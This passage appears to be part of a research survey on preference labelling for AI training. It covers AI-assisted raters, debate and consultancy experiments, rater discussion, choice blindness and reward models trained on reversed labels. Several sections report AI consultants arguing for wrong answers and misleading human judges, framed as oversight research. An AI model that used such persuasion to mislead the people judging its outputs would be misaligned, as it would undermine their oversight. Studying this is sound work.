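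Differences between groups don't easily explain the main pattern, though. More careful raters should do better on most items, whether or not the model gets them right. Assisted raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as they would if they were adopting its answers. The pattern also holds for individual raters when every dataset counts equally. With Top-N, q₁ was 10.7 points higher and q₀ 12.6 points lower. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts changed in the same two directions.

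### A preference that all three raters reversed

The pairs of chatbot replies are the items in the study most like ordinary preference labels. The reference answer for each pair was the reply the original user had preferred.

In one pair, a user asked whether studies had found that music could have bad effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four points. Reply A ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie, while reply B had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred A. The Top-N assistant favoured B, partly because the question about a movie seemed out of place. All three raters who saw its suggestions chose B, as did all three who worked through the smaller questions.

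The assistant's objection was reasonable given what it and the raters could see, although this looks like over-reliance. The researchers had left out the earlier conversation, where the user may well have mentioned the movie. The unassisted raters also lacked that information, though they matched the user's choice. Showing everyone the earlier messages might have settled the matter better than any advice about which reply to choose.

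Outside raters were generally poor at predicting what these users preferred. On the 412 held-out pairs, raters matched the user's choice 46.1% of the time without assistance, 50.2% with Top-N and 44.7% with the smaller questions. Random guessing would match it about half the time. For these pairs, q₀ is how often raters sided with the user when the model did not. If q₀ falls, raters have moved towards the model's preference, but they may still have judged the visible text soundly.

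## Debate between AIs and discussion among raters

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a rater, usually called the judge, picks one. The judge hears the case for both answers, unlike a rater who sees only one assistant's answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

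One of the experiments below included a question about the main concern of an alien spaceship in a short story. The wrong answer was that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for this answer accurately quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and a judge who hadn't read the story might well be persuaded. The opposing side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. In a longer debate, the judge could then ask the wrong side for a line that mentions them, and it would be unable to provide one.

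This protection works only if the truth is easier to defend than the falsehood. If a debater can make a false answer sound just as good, the judge can only guess. The judge must also be able to check something, such as whether a quotation is real. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this requirement using how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If those rates are 10% and 15%, a false claim gets through at most 25% of the time.

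### Four experiments with the same kind of story

Four experiments between 2022 and 2024 used hard questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

In the earliest of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. The 194 crowd workers who served as judges could look at the whole story for 90 seconds. They rotated through three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments.

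Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. In a pilot, time limits between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference.

The researchers suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. They added written rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), kept the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges could still read the story and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% when given the story and quotations, and right 72.2% and wrong 20.7% when also given arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not significant.

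Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge questioned both sides and decided when to stop. There was no time limit, but longer debates reduced the judge's score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

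Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Raising p from 50% to 60% added 0.26 points, enough to offset the penalty for five extra rounds.

The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single advisor who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. When people did the arguing, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 did, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in consultancies, so debate had little deception to counter. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, whereas human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time.

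The conditions weren't perfectly matched. The researchers added the consultancies months after the debates began, and six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters helped judges answer questions about stories more accurately. The system wrote 16 versions of each argument with GPT-4 Turbo and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The 21 judges read a three-round transcript of at most 900 words, with verified quotations, but not the story itself. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on questions of this kind.

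| Experiment | Could judges read the story? | Limit | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Yes | 90 seconds | No higher than the comparison | Highest with story and quotations |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Yes | 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% (story and quotations) |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No | Score penalty per round | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
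| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | No | Three rounds, 900 words | 88% | 78% (consultancy), 60% (no help) |

Khan and colleagues also used language models as judges to test whether the truth is easier to defend. Debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. In consultancy, more persuasive advisors made the judge less accurate.

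### Why the results differ

Hiding the story probably explains much of the difference. In the two-turn experiment, judges without arguments were right about 81% of the time when they chose an answer, so debate had little room to help. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges without help saw only the question and the two answers.

The experiments also differed in what they compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues gave the comparison group both sides' quotations, which tested whether arguments add anything to the evidence. Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, compared debate with one-sided advice, and no group in their human experiments saw both sides' quotations without arguments. All four results would make sense if judges benefit from having each side choose evidence but gain little from the arguments. The amount of evidence alone can't explain the results, since human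 consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%).

The number of rounds seems less important. The two-turn experiment included rebuttals and still found no benefit. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), model judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two, although human judges might differ. Khan and colleagues also found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions during the debate or only read it.

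All of these judges were trying to find the correct answer to a question, whereas raters who give preference labels choose between two outputs, and there may be no correct choice. If the question is whether coffee is good for you, two honest debaters could each win by describing a different kind of coffee drinker. Michael and colleagues warn that when a question is ambiguous, a debater might persuade the judge to accept an interpretation that goes against the judge's own interests.

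### Judges with strong prior beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which participants already had opinions, unlike an obscure story. Of the participants, 34 held mainstream views of the disease and 34 were skeptical of those views. GPT-4o argued one or both sides over three rounds, citing reference sources, and participants could ask questions. Each participant gave a true-or-false answer before and after the debate. Experts set the reference answers by checking the claims against scientific papers.

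Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The published figures also show how many answers changed in each direction.

| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 15.5% | 8.6% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 15.4% | 22.9% | −7.5 |
| Skeptical, debate | 17.6% | 10.6% | +7.0 |
| Skeptical, consultancy | 19.9% | 14.9% | +5.0 |

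Debate did better than consultancy because fewer people gave up a correct answer, not because it corrected more wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream participants most, but they are referring to its lead over consultancy, which was largest in that group. Compared with their own first answers, mainstream and other participants both gained about seven points with debate.

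As with the AI verdicts in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the effect of consultancy depended on whether the consultant was right. Participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong.

Debate was no better than consultancy at changing firmly held mistakes. Among participants who started out wrong with at least 70% confidence, a third switched to the right answer after a debate and 42% did after a consultancy, though this difference could be due to chance. Participants also remained overconfident. Their squared error was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

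No group answered twice without hearing any arguments, so the comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable than either set of before-and-after figures.

In a 2026 experiment with stronger debaters, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known facts in science and technology, with three turns each of up to 100 words. For example, a participant might start out believing that supersonic airliners never existed, then read a debate about American policy towards them. Each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

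The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate because the debate group started below chance. If its members had ignored the debate and answered again at random, accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, which is few enough that the final nine-point gap could be due to chance.

Another group read debates before discussing them with other people. This group and the debate group combined were right 61.3% of the time after reading, which is better evidence that people end up above chance. People who read a debate before discussing it with two AI systems were right only 54.3% of the time. These figures are all far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The topics were different, so the gap can't be attributed to one cause. Judges may have had less to check because Carro and colleagues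 gave their debaters no special source to quote from.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that AI systems should make the judge's task easier by reducing their disagreement to a simple point the judge can verify. For the spaceship question, that point would be whether the story mentions bounty hunters.

### When raters discuss their labels

Raters can also hear the opposing case from each other. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers labelled short texts alone, then discussed the ones they disagreed on. In one task they judged whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and in the other whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. The texts were not AI outputs.

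Each group started with three people, one of whom disagreed with the other two. They typed their reasons in a chat over two rounds. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable". The researchers counted a dispute as settled only if everyone chose the same label. They analysed 308 groups, of which 102 had lost a member, leaving two people with opposite labels.

Groups were less likely to settle a dispute when members blamed it on personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In a statistical model, the odds of settlement were about nine times lower if every member named personal taste than if none did. The odds were about four times lower for unclear definitions and contradictory evidence. But members gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree.

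The type of task mattered less than the researchers expected. Groups were no less likely to settle disputes about sarcasm, which had no formal definition, than disputes about people and places. Some disputes needed little discussion. In one, a worker reread the review and realized that the whole thing was a joke. That worker might have changed the label after rereading the review without any discussion.

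Carro and colleagues provide a more recent test that involves AI outputs. After reading an AI debate and answering again, 127 participants discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, then gave a third answer. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, a net loss of one correct answer. They had already read the case for each side, so the discussion may have had little to add. (They were still judging facts, not saying which of two outputs they preferred.)

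Majority voting also added little. Carro and colleagues report their largest gains from majority votes, which rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. But individuals in the debate and discussion groups that supplied those votes were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so the votes gained more mainly because they started lower.

### Discussing how chatbots should behave

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked members of the public to discuss rules for chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after a weekend of online discussion. Participants received arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small groups by video and asked experts questions.

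| Share of participants, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose using past conversations without telling the user | 43% → 57% | 49% → 62% | 36% → 47% | 36% → 52% |
| Favour using them if the user knows and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Want chatbots to say they are bots in every response | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |

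These are opinions about policy, which can differ from preference labels. For example, someone may want chatbots to avoid offensive jokes in general but still pick the more offensive of two jokes as funnier.

Some of the change in opinion came from people forming a view for the first time. In Germany, the share who didn't know whether chatbots meant to provide information should favour predictable answers fell from 14% to 3%, while the share who agreed rose from 63% to 75%.

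The weekend combined discussion with written arguments and expert advice, so the results don't isolate the effect of talking to other people. A control group of another 1,108 people answered both surveys without attending. The table shows how much the participants' views changed, without subtracting the changes in the control group.

### Persuasion or conformity

When raters agree after a discussion, someone may have offered a good reason, or the minority may have gone along with the majority. Either can make labels more accurate. Suppose three people label an item independently and each is right 70% of the time. The table compares what happens if everyone joins the majority with what happens if anyone who has the right answer persuades the rest.

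| | Before discussion | Everyone joins the majority | Right answer always persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in full agreement | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Average accuracy | 70% | 78.4% | 97.3% |

Conformity raises accuracy by more than eight points here without anyone learning anything, and a developer could get the same result by taking a majority vote. Conformity and persuasion lead to different results only in the 18.9% of groups where one person is right and two are wrong. In those groups, pure conformity would always make the one person switch to the wrong answer, while perfect persuasion would always make the other two switch to the right one.

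To see who changed their label in those groups, researchers need each person's private label from before and after the discussion, not only the group's final answer. Keeping labels private also means that nobody has to defend one in front of the group. Schaekermann and colleagues collected labels this way, but they offered a bonus only if every member chose the correct answer, so a lone dissenter could never earn it. This rule gave unsure workers a reason to guess what the others would choose.

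Even when raters give their labels privately, how others voted can influence them more than the arguments do. To check for this, Schaekermann and colleagues had one group of workers reconsider after seeing only how others had voted, and another group reconsider with no new information. They conclude that discussion can improve accuracy and that exchanging reasons is important to this, but these two control groups had only 26 and 24 people.

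Having many separate groups discuss the same item is another way to test whether raters conform to the majority or respond to reasons. Suppose 60% of raters initially favour label A. About 65% of randomly formed groups of three will then start with a majority for A. If raters conform, those groups will settle on A and the other 35% on B. If raters respond to reasons and one label has much better reasons behind it, most groups should choose that label, whichever one their majority initially favoured.

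The Community Forum offers a rough version of this test because each country held its own discussions. Opposition to the undisclosed use of past conversations rose by 11 to 16 points in all four countries. Pressure within individual groups doesn't easily explain such a consistent shift, but slanted briefing materials could.

The most direct test is to create a majority that is wrong, which Carro and colleagues did with panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed each judge to hold a true or false belief about the topic, so that the majority was right in some panels and wrong in others. After reading a debate, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% for the minority and 5.1% for the majority.

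Judges in the minority showed no clear tendency to keep correct answers more often than wrong ones. Without the consensus rule, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those in a wrong minority switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In panels that mixed different models, judges in a wrong minority switched more often than those in a correct one.

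People may not behave like these models, but a researcher could run the same test on human raters with scripted comments. One group would see two other raters choose the wrong label without explanation, a second would see the same votes with a plausible argument, and a third would see only the argument. If raters in the first group abandon correct labels as often as those in the second, the argument has added nothing to the effect of being outnumbered.

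## Whether better-informed labels converge on one verdict

A rater who changes a label after a debate may be getting closer to the idealized verdict, or may just be following the latest argument. A single change can't show which. If there is one verdict to find, a series of aids should lead raters towards it, and researchers can check for this in four ways:

- Later aids flip fewer labels than earlier ones.
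- Different aids, or the same aids in another order, lead to the same label.
- Raters who began with opposite labels end with the same one, without relying on one shared source.
- Where a reference answer exists, labels move towards it.

Falling flip rates are the easiest of these to measure. Suppose the first aid flips 20% of labels and each later aid flips half as many as the one before. Then any number of aids can flip at most 40% of labels in total, so at least 60% never change. But flip rates can also fall because raters get tired, defend their earlier answers, or happened to receive the most useful aid first. Some labels also flip with no aid at all, so the rate won't reach zero, and each stage needs its own no-aid comparison.

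Labels can also become more accurate with each aid that raters receive and still depend on the order of the aids. Suppose two identical raters each judge ten pairs of answers and get the same six right. Both then receive the source documents and an AI critique, but in opposite orders.

| | No aid | One aid | Both aids | Pair 10 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, then critique | 6 right | 9 right | 10 right | Right |
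| Critique, then documents | 6 right | 8 right | 9 right | Wrong |

Pair 10 is about whether to take a medicine with food. Both raters start out preferring the wrong answer because it is more detailed. The critique attacks the right answer, quoting a sentence from the patient leaflet out of context. One rater reads the leaflet first, switches to the right answer, and then notices that the critique has taken the sentence out of context. The other reads the critique first, looks for the sentence in the leaflet, finds it and stops reading.

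Whichever aid comes first, accuracy rises at each step, and raters change fewer labels after the second aid than after the first. Yet two raters with the same information end with opposite labels on pair 10. The reference answer shows which of them is wrong, but if the pair had been two poems, nothing would show that either label was wrong.

Average accuracy can hide many such conflicts. If raters are 90% accurate on two-way choices under both orders, the two orders could produce opposite labels on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the items.

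### What existing studies measured

Most experiments on aids compare labels with and without one, so they can't show whether later changes are smaller than earlier ones. But Evans and colleagues collected three answers from each person over time, and Carro and colleagues collected answers before a debate, after it, and after a group discussion. The discussion left accuracy almost unchanged, so the labels may have settled, or about as many may have flipped from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

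More information doesn't always make raters agree more. In a study by Siro and colleagues, agreement about usefulness first rose and then fell as raters saw more of a conversation.

Fogliato and colleagues, in an experiment with radiologists, and Bago and colleagues, in one with news headlines, varied whether people committed to an early answer before giving a final one. In both experiments, committing early made a modest difference to the final answer. Neither experiment gave people two different aids and varied which came first.

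There is also indirect evidence that order matters. In Jain and colleagues' study, AI assistance became less useful once raters had practised, so the effect of an aid can depend on what the rater has already learned.

There is stronger evidence that better-informed raters move towards a reference answer than that they agree with each other, at least where they can check the facts, as in the experiments on false headlines and on debates with verified quotations. Political scientists agreed little better than chance on the hardest texts in Nakamura and colleagues' study, and discussion often failed to settle disputes that people attributed to personal taste.

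### Agreement from a shared source

When raters come to agree, they may have taken their reasons from the same source. For example, in a small pilot reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write a critique, without a score, of a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. Four newly recruited people read the critique and rated the paper. They could also consult the paper itself, which two of them did.

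| | Ratings | Average | Average gap between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 | 5.75 | 2.5 |
| New raters with the AI critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 | 0.5 |

On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone's scores near the borderline.

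This comparison covers only one paper, and the two sets of ratings came from different people. The researchers also chose the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, so four new reviewers would probably have agreed more closely even without a critique. If the critique did cause the agreement, it did so without recommending a score. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the paper based on its own critique, it gave an 8.

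Agreement among raters should count as convergence only if they reached it from separate critiques, preferably by different authors. If four people each read a different critique and all gave the paper a 5, that would be much better evidence that it deserved a 5 than if they had all read the same critique.

### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

Convergence also assumes that raters already have a preference, which the aids then clarify. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice, using a method psychologists call choice blindness. In the original 2005 version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and most didn't notice that they were looking at the rejected face when they explained their choice.

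Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of short chatbot answers to choose between. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under a heading that said the participant had selected it as the better one, and asked for a justification. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the answer the participant had rejected. The answer shown had no A or B label, and the other answer was no longer visible.

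Participants missed the swap in 182 of 200 cases, or 91% (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star" by linking the name to Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer in its place, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

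Language models then sorted the justifications according to which answer they described, and a person checked the results.

| Justification | Share of swapped cases |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 9.0% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped-in answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

The result is weaker evidence against settled preferences than the 91% figure makes it seem. Participants never chose between the two answers again, so missing a swap doesn't show that they would have changed their label. They may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had picked, and might still have picked it again if shown both. About a third of the justifications fitted the original choice, so some people evidently remembered their reasons even though they didn't object. Participants also had to raise the problem themselves, on a page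 where they were asked only why they liked the answer. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

The experiment does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference, since a fifth of the justifications defended an answer the person had rejected. The false record may also affect later choices. Wu cites earlier research in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured it when they chose again. If the same happens with chatbot answers, a rater's final label could depend on what someone told them about their first one.

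### Swapped labels in a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how much reversed labels harm training. The data were 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, not the 50 participants' choices. Wu reversed a random share of the labels and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion.

The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong in this way for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one. But accuracy, the usual check of how often the model scores the preferred answer higher, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

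The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures differ. If 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap between their scores is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. Reversing 16% of the labels at random changes A's share to

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772

and the gap to ln(0.772 / 0.228) = 1.22. The gap has shrunk by 44%, but A still has the higher score, so a test that only asks which answer is ahead gives the same result.

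Which labels were reversed also mattered. Both models lost nearly all of their signal when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, but kept most of it when the reversed 30% had the largest gaps. This is worrying if raters reverse their labels most often on close calls, as the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests.

Wu also used the smaller model's scores to choose the best of up to 64 chatbot answers, then judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Even so, the models trained on reversed labels gave their chosen answers higher scores as the number of answers increased.

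None of this establishes how many real labels favour the wrong output. An ordinary labelling platform records the rater's original click, and failing to notice a later swap doesn't change that record. The two experiments show that raters can be unaware of what they chose and that reward models can hide bad labels, but the 91% from the first can't be used as the label error rate in the second.

### Preferences formed on the spot

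Ghafouri and colleagues argue more directly that some labels don't reflect a settled preference. They use the term "constructed preference" for a judgment that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In PRISM, for example, one rater scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" twice, at 87 and 54. The rater may have seen the reply as balanced one time and evasive the other.

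Wording can have a similar effect. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. That rater may have misread one of the prompts. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. But 70.8% differed by less than 15, so raters were mostly fairly consistent, even on prompts selected to test their consistency.

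Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether removing inconsistent raters would change the majority's verdict. Their filter groups prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computes for each rater

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same size

The random sets come from the same rater's scores on all themes. A value well below 1 means the rater gives more similar scores to prompts on one theme than to prompts in general.

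The researchers simulated panels of five raters, counting a score above 50 as a vote that the prompt was harmful. Removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters scored harm 13 points higher on average than those removed.

The filter doesn't test whether a rater would repeat a label, though. A careful rater might give 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods, and stand by both scores, but the wide gap within one theme would make the rater look inconsistent. A rater who gave every self-harm prompt a 90 without reading it closely would look consistent. The filter may therefore select people who judge by topic rather than people with settled preferences.

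Changing who votes would also flip some labels even if consistency made no difference. An appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. (The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the two counts, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts and 28 is 18.6% of about 150.) If 55% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite majorities 48% of the time. Repeating the simulation reduces this noise, but a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how much of the change is due to consistency.

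### How unstable labels can still be informative

A person can give unstable answers on one item and still have a firm verdict on another. Someone who can't decide between two greetings may always reject a recipe that contains poison. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that genuine preferences exist, and expect them to last over time, hold when the wording changes, predict what people do and fit with their related attitudes.

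Even an unstable label can carry information if the rater's chance of choosing A is itself stable. Suppose a person prefers A in 75% of the moods and settings in which someone might ask. Two of that person's labels will match only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, but many labels together will show the 75% preference, and a reward model can learn from them to score A 1.10 points higher than B.

The same 75% could come from a different population, in which everyone is perfectly stable but people disagree.

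| | Labels for A | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater chooses A 75% of the time | 75% | 62.5% |
| Three raters in four always choose A, the fourth always B | 75% | 100% |

A dataset with one label per rater can't distinguish raters who are each undecided from raters who have each settled on different answers, and the reward model would learn the same scores from both groups. An aid might help each undecided rater settle on one answer. Raters who have already settled have no single verdict to reach together unless some of them are missing a fact.

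A stable probability also depends on the setting in which researchers collect the labels. If the labelling screen always draws attention to length, raters might choose the longer answer 75% of the time there and 40% of the time elsewhere. More labels from that screen would make the 75% estimate more precise but wouldn't show what the same people prefer when they use the chatbot.

### Different ways to idealize a rater

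Even with unlimited time and information, one person might reach different verdicts by different routes. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes this argument about values in general. It examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some idealizing procedure, which might involve learning every relevant fact or reflecting for a very long time. An idealized verdict on a pair of chatbot answers is likewise the verdict a person would reach after such a procedure.

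Carlsmith contrasts people with a robot whose program contains the goal of making paperclips. Someone could make the robot more intelligent, then read its program to check that the goal was still there. People have a jumble of desires, habits and beliefs that often conflict, rather than a written goal. The idealizing procedure is supposed to turn this jumble into a consistent set of values, so nobody can test it by checking whether it preserved the right ones.

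One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. They may regard the book as brainwashing now, but they would see it as insight after reading it. The ideal version of this person would value very different things depending on whether they had read the novel, and the facts about the novel don't settle whether they should have.

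People given all the relevant information may still not converge on one verdict, because the order in which they receive it could matter. Carlsmith thinks it possible that a person who read the same books and had the same experiences in a different order would end up with very different values.

Someone therefore has to choose the procedure, and Carlsmith considers three bases for the choice. It could be independent of what the person cares about, but then it is unclear why the person should accept the result. It could rest on the person's present attitudes, but these may conflict or leave the choice open. Or it could rest on their idealized attitudes, but that is circular, because nobody knows what those attitudes are until they have chosen a procedure. He concludes that people can decide to trust some hypothetical version of themselves, but that no such version automatically has authority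 over them.

The argument also applies to labels about taste. A rater who spends a year reading plain modern verse might come to find ornate poems fussy, but the same rater might have come to find plain poems thin after a year of reading ornate verse. In either case the rater would know more about poetry than before, yet the labels would be opposite.

It is much weaker when the rater already has a clear goal. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot that feels nothing. Once he learns this, he stops caring about its happiness. Alfred was mistaken by his own standard, and any procedure that told him the truth would correct him. Carlsmith accepts that people can be wrong in this way about how to get what they already value.

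Many preference labels are like Alfred's case. A rater who wants working code and picks a program that crashes has made a mistake, whether a test, an expert or an AI critique reveals it. The order in which such a rater receives aids can still mislead them, as it did with the medicine leaflet, but the rater can correct that error by reading the rest of the leaflet.

The aids in labelling studies are also far milder than the procedures that trouble Carlsmith, who imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. A rater can understand in advance what an hour with the source documents involves and say whether they would trust the label they gave afterwards. A developer could use only aids that raters approve of in advance. That would exclude a lot of manipulation, but it wouldn't guarantee a single verdict, because the poetry reader might approve of either year of reading.

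How often this happens is an empirical question, and Carlsmith's thought experiments don't answer it.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers would need to give raters the same aids in different orders, and track their labels over several stages, to tell whether the labels converge or depend on the order. One design would use 200 pairs of chatbot answers, 100 with reference answers that the raters can't see and 100 where the choice is mainly a matter of taste. The aids could be source documents, an AI critique and a specialist's note.

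The researchers would randomly assign raters to the six possible orders of the three aids, so that each aid appeared equally often at each stage. If the aid given third changed fewer labels than the aid given first, the reason couldn't be that the most useful aid had always come first.

Raters would give a private label at the start and after each aid. A seventh group would label the pairs at the same four points but get no aid, to measure how many labels change without aid. Because early answers can influence later ones, half the raters in each of the six orders would skip the earlier labels and answer only after the third aid.

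The researchers would also have different models and specialists write several versions of the critique and the note. Otherwise, raters could agree for the reason suspected in the peer-review pilot.

For each pair of answers, let p₁ be the share of raters who choose A after one order of aids and p₂ the share after another. Two raters from different groups disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two raters from the same group disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂), depending on the group. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

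extra disagreement between orders = (p₁ − p₂)²

If 80% choose A after one order and 40% after the other, raters from different groups disagree 56% of the time and raters from the same group disagree 40% of the time on average. The difference is 0.16, the square of the 0.4 gap between the groups' rates of choosing A. If order has no effect, the difference is zero, however inconsistent the raters are or however much their tastes differ, so this measure isolates the effect of order.

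The researchers would need about 95 raters in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 60% to 40% on a single pair, at the 5% significance level. They would need fewer raters per pair to test only whether order matters on average. If the judgments are independent, collecting ten final labels per pair in each of two orders, across 100 pairs, would give a similar chance of detecting a 14-point difference on every pair.

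If each rater judged 20 pairs, collecting ten labels per pair would take 100 raters in each of the six orders. At ten minutes per aid, each rater would spend ten hours on the aids, for a total of 6,000 hours. By comparison, the 43 researchers in Si and colleagues' study spent about 4,400 hours carrying out their ideas.

A month later, all the raters would label the pairs again without seeing their earlier labels. Half of those who had received aids would first see all three aids side by side, and the other half would see only the answers. If labels still varied with the original order of the aids among raters who saw only the answers, but not among those who saw everything together, the differences probably came from anchoring or forgotten evidence, which a better procedure could correct. If the differences persisted in both halves on matters of taste, while labels on the factual pairs moved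 towards the reference answers whatever the order, raters would be converging on one verdict about the facts but could reach several about taste, depending on what they had read first.
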